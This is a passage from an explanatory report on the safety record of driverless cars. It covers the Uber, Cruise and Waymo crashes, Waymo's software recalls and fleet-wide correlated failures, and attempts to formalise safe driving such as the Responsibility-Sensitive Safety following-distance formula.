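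An ordinary Volvo of the same model might have done better. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds before impact until 1 second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided her or hit her more slowly.

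The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators at work. The NTSB also cites research showing that people get worse at spotting a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. A human backup is therefore likely to be least alert when the software is good but not yet good enough to drive alone.

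Uber changed the software to keep a record of an object's path when its classification changed, to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. The company also put a second operator back in each car.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

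The woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of a junction. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan in that lane hit her at about 22 mph without braking first, and its driver later fled.

The Cruise car had sped up from about 5 mph to 13 mph while the woman was still crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could have met, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. After they collided, it tracked her only intermittently.

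The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had braked at that instant, but the software did not command the brakes until half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Few people could have reacted in time either. But the Nissan had hit her in full view 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and an attentive driver might have started braking then. A cautious driver might have slowed even earlier, after seeing her stranded in the next lane. In this stage of the crash, a person would probably have done about as well as the software or somewhat better.

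The car then behaved far worse than an attentive person would have. Its front wheel ran over the woman, and it stopped with her underneath. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, and the software wrongly identified the collision as one. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and dragged her for 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

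Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

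Exponent found no broken hardware or software, so the dragging came from the design. The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. Pulling over usually does this, but not with a person under the car. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving quickly because the public had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them.

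### How Cruise lost its permits

The next day, Cruise showed city officials a video that included the dragging, but reporters saw one that ended at impact. California's DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left the dragging out. According to Koopman, more than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about it by the time Cruise was talking to regulators and reporters.

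The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company had failed to disclose, according to Cruise. Cruise then stopped driverless operations and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports.

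After a 2023 crash, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. It paid another $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a further $500,000 penalty and a deferred prosecution agreement, which resolved a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record. Cruise later abandoned the robotaxi business.

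Koopman argues that the mishandled disclosure, more than the crash, caused Cruise's service to fail. The disclosure also weakens the evidence about driverless cars in general, because that evidence relies heavily on companies' own reports. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA, it found four that needed more detail about what the automated driving system had done.

### Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026

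At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large Chevrolet Suburban just ahead.

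The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. Waymo reports that the car braked to less than 6 mph before hitting her and that, according to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph, so if Waymo's figures are right, the software probably spared her a much worse injury.

Waymo's comparison does not address whether the car should already have been going more slowly as it passed a line of vehicles that could hide children outside a school at drop-off time. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

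A simple calculation suggests that a car still keeping to 15 mph would probably not have hit her. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each foot of road. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph lowers the square from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. The calculation is rough because the speeds are rounded and real braking is not perfectly steady.

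Billy Riggs, who directs an autonomous vehicle programme at the University of San Francisco, defends Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He says that its cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. Both points are fair, but they don't show that 17 mph was slow enough.

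The software therefore probably did better than an attentive person approaching at the same speed. But a cautious person who had slowed down for the queue might not have hit her at all. By the same calculation, even someone with the slower reactions in Waymo's model could have stopped in time from about 10 mph.

After the crash, a remote assistance worker in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. In the Cruise case, a bystander made the call, and Koopman found no sign that anyone from the company had done so.

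The NTSB had not published a probable cause by September 2026. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, five days after the crash. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and in November it opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

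### Waymo, Dallas, August 2026

Late on Friday 7 August 2026, a man in Dallas stepped into the road on the far side from an empty Waymo. An SUV hit him from behind at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. He died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the details that Waymo and the police released.

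The start of the crash closely resembles the Cruise case, but the two cars behaved very differently.

| | Cruise, San Francisco | Waymo, Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the person in another lane | Sped up from about 13 to 18 mph | Slowed from about 24 to 5 mph |
| Speed at contact | 18.6 mph | About 5 mph |
| Point of contact | Front of the car, which then ran over her | Left rear side |
| After contact | Stopped, then dragged her 20 feet | Stopped |

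Waymo says its software detected the man from about 150 feet away and slowed the car in case he crossed into its lane. Cruise's software also detected the woman well in advance, but it treated her as no longer relevant once she left the car's lane. An attentive person in the Waymo's place would probably have done no better, and many drivers would not have slowed so much for someone on the other side of the road. The police said nobody was at fault.

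The Dallas crash does not show that Waymo has solved the problem that caused the dragging, because the man hit the side of the car and its software did not have to detect whether someone was trapped underneath. The figures for the car's speed and detection distance also come from Waymo. Alvarez reports that Brad Templeton, an industry veteran, thinks Waymo has been much more open about the crash than Cruise was about its own.

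Staying put can also cause harm. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and it stayed there until rescuers lifted it off. KQED reports that a passer-by heard him screaming for help. Waymo says that he opened the door at 35 mph and tried to get out before the car stopped. Whatever the cause, a human driver could have heard him and perhaps rolled the car off his foot. A rule never to move after an impact would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco but would not have helped in Scottsdale.

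### Other deaths, and involvement versus fault

Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that another death, in January 2025, was the first in the United States in a crash involving a car with nobody at the wheel. An empty Waymo was waiting in a queue at a San Francisco traffic light when a speeding car hit the line of cars, killing a passenger in another vehicle and a dog. Neither a human nor an automated driver could have done much about it from a stationary car.

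Including Herzberg's death, that makes three fatal crashes involving an ADS, though there may be others. Two of the three happened with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's published safety comparison does not cover the Dallas death.

NHTSA's reports and the crash rates both record whether a car was involved in a crash but not whether it was at fault, so the San Francisco crash counts as a fatal crash for Waymo. Counting crashes this way is fair when comparing rates but misleading when describing a single crash.

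In July 2026, a crash involving a Waymo critically injured a woman in Los Angeles. One local news site ran the headline *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026). But according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), Waymo said another car had hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and run into the Waymo. The police were still investigating the next day.

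The same month, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach seriously injured a cyclist and pushed the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. The report is reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The crash counts as a serious-injury crash involving a Waymo, although by this account the other car caused the injury.

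The NTSB leaves decisions about fault to police, courts and insurers, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Shaban notes that by January 2025 Waymo's driverless cars had been in about 30 crashes with an injury, and that the company expected to pay liability claims for only two.

Fault is too narrow a test of how well a car drives. Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, and the NTSB thinks drugs may have impaired her judgement, but an attentive driver would probably have saved her. Koopman similarly argues that Cruise's automated driving system has to respond sensibly even when someone else starts a collision.

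### Mechanisms and rates

An investigation can uncover a flaw that crash counts would miss. Before Herzberg's death, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and two were vandalism. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard, and in the other, the operator steered into a parked car to avoid oncoming traffic. The NTSB established from the logs of the crash that killed Herzberg that the software lost track of a pedestrian's path whenever it reclassified the pedestrian. None of the earlier incidents had pointed to this flaw.

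Investigators who know how a failure happened can also tell when it could happen again. Cruise recalled 950 cars over the problem behind the dragging. A good average safety record would not have protected the next person trapped under one of those cars, but Cruise's chief executive had called the dragging an "extremely rare event" and cited the company's overall record when deciding to keep the fleet running.

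Investigations cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators and reporters choose crashes that are deadly, strange or politically sensitive. They rarely hear about the times when a car slowed for someone in the next lane and nothing happened. If the man in Dallas had not died, the public would not know that the Waymo slowed early. Human drivers' crashes also get much less scrutiny, so anyone comparing a few detailed accounts of software errors with thousands of brief police reports could easily conclude that the software is more dangerous than human drivers.

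Rare events will happen more often as fleets grow. Cruise staff described the sequence that led to the San Francisco crash as an "insane hypothetical", but less than three years later another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car in Dallas.

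## Recalls and faults repeated across a fleet

A human driver's bad habit, such as rolling through stop signs, stays with that driver. A fleet of driverless cars runs only a few versions of the same software, so a fault in one car is usually present in thousands. This is called correlated failure. A company can also correct its whole fleet within days.

Correlation can make errors happen together without changing their average number. Suppose 4,000 cars make a total of one serious error a day, on average. If the errors are independent, as they roughly are for human drivers, a day with seven or more should occur about once in 33 years. If they all come from a shared fault that causes errors on only one day in a hundred, there will be 100 errors on that day and none on the other 99. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

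Waymo owns its cars and usually installs new software itself, so a recalled car rarely has to leave the road. The table lists five recalls that Waymo filed with NHTSA within a year.

| Filed | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moving off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | 3,067 | Software update, finished before the filing |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791 | At first, limits on where and when the cars drive |
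| June 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes and carrying on | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update |

The first three counts come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. The other two come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the recall documents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* (2026) repeats a count from press reports of 3,871 for November, but that figure is from June.

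These numbers count the cars that had the software, not the cars that drove incorrectly. Waymo estimated that 100% of the cars had the school-bus defect, though it knew of only 12 citations.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers in both directions must generally wait until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the sign.

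On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. It paused, drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

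Schools in Austin later documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six, according to Claims Journal. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted what other road users meant to do. After the update, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the ADS sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and moved it off to clear the road.

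The rule about priority vehicles had been in earlier software without causing this problem, and became dangerous only when combined with the new predictions. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but the fault did not yet exist, so those miles could not have revealed it. Koopman argues similarly in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new, different software had driven the earlier miles, and their safety record did not predict safety around school buses.

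Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a company committee approved an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule, and all the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December and reported that the fault had caused no collisions.

GovTech reports a complaint from the Austin school district that five more violations happened after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place to solve the problem. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because the rollout took until 17 November, so the five cases show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but not necessarily that the fix failed. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports a violation on 1 December, which is stronger evidence that the fix failed because every affected car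 had the update by then.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving, but Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, this time after a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus was picking up children on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

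The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four ahead of the Waymo and one behind it. There was no crash.

The software had correctly stopped the car and sent a worker the right question. A different worker might have answered it correctly, so the worker's mistake was not a correlated failure. But if every car in the fleet will accept one person's "No" in this situation, they all share the weakness in the procedure.

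A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how the software or remote staff decide that a car may go forward despite a stopped school bus. Requiring a second confirmation would reduce the risk of a wrong decision. The car would wait longer, but that seems a minor drawback near a school bus.

### NHTSA's query into the school-bus fix

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to check whether the December recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

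The finding that most incidents came after the fix shows that the fix was incomplete, but it could still have reduced the rate of violations. Suppose it cut violations per mile by 80%, and NHTSA counted two months of driving before it and nine months of school traffic afterwards. If Waymo also drove 50% more miles per month in the later period, 57% of the incidents would still come after the fix.

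Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses have enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on people noticing the violations.

### Flooded roads

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but its software slowed the car instead of stopping it.

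Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was likely. It filed the recall on 6 May, while still working on a permanent remedy. NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to amend the filing to describe the remedy.

The interim restriction reduced the risk but did not improve the software's ability to judge water. It works only if Waymo can predict where a flood will be, so a car could still encounter a flooded road if a water main burst on a dry day.

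### Freeway construction zones

The freeway problem began in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one such event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

Then, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, as saying the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

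Waymo gave two causes: the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software prioritised clearing the road for the bus when the car should have waited. In both cases, the software gave too much priority to a sensible aim.

Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones better, give the zones higher priority and slow down whenever they might be in one. Waymo also made remote assistance better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

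### California's freeway restriction and two more recalls

California's DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, after the incursion on US 101 and the attempt to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280. The patrol was running a traffic break. The Waymo briefly went onto the shoulder, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

The DMV called driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the agency reasoned that the cars kept entering zones with construction workers and equipment, and that incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents.

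*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that nobody had been hurt on US 101 and no car had collided with anything. Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept, because Rivers reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, or eleven in 40 days. The last three happened four days after the US 101 incursion, when Waymo was still sending driverless cars onto freeways.

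Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced the two November recalls on 20 November. Waymo had no permanent remedy yet for the closed-lane problem and kept the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that drivers there sometimes have to ignore the normal rules, for example by waiting at a green light because an officer has a hand up. Waymo's cars did not always stay stopped in that situation. The company had already updated the software when it filed the recall.

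### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless cars can also fail at the same time because of an event outside the software. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many traffic signals. Waymo cars stopped at intersections around the city and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff could not keep up, and the cars stayed stopped in the road until staff replied.

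Requests for remote help can back up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a power cut raises requests to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait ten minutes for an answer.

Having a car check with a person is a sensible precaution when one car needs help, but not when hundreds need it for the same reason, because they all depend on the same staff. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights are out. An earthquake would be harder to handle because it could also cut the data connection that remote assistance needs.

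### Blocked emergency vehicles

A stopped car can do serious harm by delaying an ambulance or fire engine. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. Cruise and Waymo were both operating in the city then.

In the most disputed case, the department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise denied this and said its video showed that the ambulance had room to pass. Even with video, it is hard to tell whether a short delay affected a patient's outcome.

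The fire department's reports show that the problem was real, but they do not give a rate to compare with human drivers. People block fire engines too, and nobody counts how often. A firefighter can shout or wave at a human driver to move, but the police-signal recall suggests that gestures have been less reliable with driverless cars. That recall involved staying stopped for an officer, though, which is a different task from moving out of the way.

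If a patient dies because a driverless car delayed an ambulance, crash records do not link the death to the car. Large emergencies are the greatest concern, because a disaster that stops many driverless cars is also likely to mean that more ambulances and fire engines need to get through.

### Warnings of severe harm

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault that led to the December recall or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so these faults did not worsen its injury record. Even one more serious crash would have lowered Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes only slightly, from about 95% to 93%.

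Koopman thinks the absence of injuries is a poor reason for comfort, and it is weak statistical evidence. Even if none of the 25 violations that the Austin and Atlanta schools documented led to a collision, the true chance of a collision per violation could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The real risk is probably far lower, but 25 cases are too few to show that.

He also argues that a human driver with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence. A defender of Waymo could answer that no human drives millions of miles a week, so a fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars do perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, whereas Waymo said in December 2025 that they did better. Settling this would require knowing how often the cars meet a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked Waymo in its December letter.

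The licence comparison is still useful in one respect. Thousands of Waymo cars share the same driving software, so a violation by one is evidence of how the others would behave, whereas we learn little about other human drivers when one of them illegally passes a school bus.

### The case that the safety system is working

The opposite view is that companies and regulators found these faults before anyone was hurt, as a safety system should. Waymo's monitoring detected its first known case of the school-bus fault on 22 September 2025, and eight weeks later every affected car had new software. When an ordinary carmaker issues a recall, many owners never bring their cars in. Human drivers, including the five who passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, get no such update.

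A reader who commented on Koopman's article would accept self-driving cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they are much safer overall and fewer people die as a result. The reader added that most people commit ten or more moving violations a day.

The number of recalls is also a poor measure of danger, because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them will have more recalls than one that does not. Waymo describes the November recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety.

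Much of the evidence of these faults came from outsiders. A media report prompted NHTSA's investigation, cameras on Austin's buses recorded many of the violations, and a driver's video of the traffic break circulated widely before the DMV's order became public. Waymo chose when to limit its service. It restricted its cars within a day of the flood, but declined to keep them away from Austin's schools at the busiest times, even though the district had reported violations after the update. Koopman suggests it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

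On balance, the record supports the optimistic view for faults that appear often and give harmless warnings first, as the school-bus fault did at least a dozen times. The record is much less reassuring about a fault that injures someone the first time it appears, as Cruise's did when its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

### Whether fixes carry over to new situations

The freeway incidents are the clearest reason to doubt that a fix for one situation will work in the next. After cars missed closure signs in Phoenix, Waymo improved their ability to detect closures. A month later, cars in the Bay Area drove between cones. Waymo then updated the software to recognise construction zones, but its cars were entering closed lanes again in the autumn. A human driver corrected for entering one closed lane would probably understand that the rule applied to every closed lane.

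The incidents may still have become rarer per mile. There were 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, while Waymo's total mileage grew by roughly half. If freeway mileage grew as fast, the rate per mile fell by a little under half. But the incidents were few and clustered, so the difference could easily be chance.

The December recall fixed one reason cars passed school buses, a software error that wrongly identified the car as being in the bus's way. It could not prevent the January violation, which came from a remote worker's answer. A company can therefore fix the fault it found and still see the same dangerous behaviour. Before declaring the problem solved, it would have to look for other ways a car could end up passing a bus.

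Later updates can also undo good behaviour, as the August 2025 release did. Replaying old failures in simulation before each release would catch a fault that came back in the same form, but would be less likely to catch one that depended on a new arrangement of cones or an unfamiliar gesture from a police officer.

Restricting the operating conditions is more dependable, because a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. But it makes trips slower and provides less experience on the roads where the software needs to improve. School buses are harder to avoid this way because they stop on ordinary streets throughout a city.

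## Attempts to write down safe driving in advance

Nobody has a complete list of what a driverless car should do, but researchers and companies have tried several ways to write at least part of one.

### Why traffic law is not enough

The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21703* (2024) forbids following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speed, the traffic and the state of the road, but specifies no distance. The Iowa Code's *Following too closely* (2025) has almost the same wording. California's basic speed law, *Section 22350* (2024), forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the conditions. Even some numerical speed limits are flexible. Under *Vehicle Code section 22351*, a driver who exceeds one can defend the charge by showing that the speed was safe at that time and place.

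A court can take time after a crash to decide what was reasonable, but driving software has to choose a following distance many times a second, so someone must first define a reasonable distance as a number.

Traffic rules also conflict. If a truck stops to unload beside a solid line, a driver who never crosses the line will sit behind it until it leaves. Most good drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round. Other rules have exceptions that need judgement. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) compares British and American rules that both tell drivers to give way to emergency vehicles "when safe to do so". Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* examines Dutch law for similar difficulties, including vague terms, conflicting rules and the need for common sense.

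Rare situations make safe driving harder to write down in advance. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes around it may be physically clear, but a car should probably turn round or take another route. Engineers could add a rule about fires, but it would not cover a fallen power line or a gas leak.

Researchers have translated parts of traffic law into formal logic so that a computer can check whether a planned path follows them. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes German motorway rules and right-of-way rules at intersections written in temporal logic, which can express order and timing, as in "after another car cuts in, restore a safe gap within a few seconds". *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns rules in ordinary language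 into Prolog, a logic programming language. Translation makes a rule precise, but people still have to decide details such as how long a safe gap is.

### A formula for following distance

The best-known answer is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They start from the legal "duty of care", which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and reduce it to five rules:

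- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give way even to people who wrongly take your right of way.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

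- *d* is the safe distance. If the formula gives a negative number, *d* is zero.
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

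Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The rear car responds in 0.3 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and will brake at 4 m/s² or more. The front car might brake at up to 8 m/s², a hard emergency stop. The safe distance is 6 + 0.1 + 53 − 25, or about 34 metres. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Safe distance at 45 mph |
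|---|---|
| As above | 34 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 57 m |
| The rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or more | 16 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 39 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 59 m |

The choice of numbers can therefore more than triple the gap. Published models differ widely even when they draw on the same regulation, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, while one of the models in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses 0.35. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car at 7, the RSS formula gives a gap of 26 metres for the longer reaction time and 14 for the shorter.

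### What the formula guarantees

RSS treats a situation as dangerous once the gap is shorter than *d*. After its response time, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Because *d* allows for the front car's hardest expected braking, the rear car can always stop in time. The same argument applies to every later dangerous moment, so the rear car never hits the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

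RSS has similar formulas for sideways gaps and oncoming cars. A car can work out the limit that each nearby vehicle places on it and obey the strictest.

The proof holds only if other drivers behave as the formula assumes. If the car in front brakes harder than *B*, the rear car may hit it. Engineers could set *B* very high, but the car would then have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary and could not keep up with normal traffic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) therefore calls for "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions, which is as vague as the wording of the law. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set those values.

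IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, covers what such models should assume about other road users. A May 2026 amendment adds more situations and kinds of road user (IEEE, 2026). A separate guide helps developers choose values, but IEEE warns that following it does not guarantee a safe system.

The formula also takes every vehicle's position and speed as given. Uber's software in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg but kept discarding the history of her movement, so even a perfect formula would have been given the wrong information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. This helps only if the systems don't make the same mistakes.

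Finally, RSS aims only to stop a car from causing crashes, so a car that follows it can still be in one. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a car that braked hard to miss a pedestrian and ended up in a collision, even though its behaviour counted as proper throughout. Mobileye predicts in *Implementing the RSS Model* that cars using RSS would be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human drivers. The proof alone does not support that figure, which also depends on how well the cars detect what is around them and how often other drivers break the assumptions.

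### Ranking the rules

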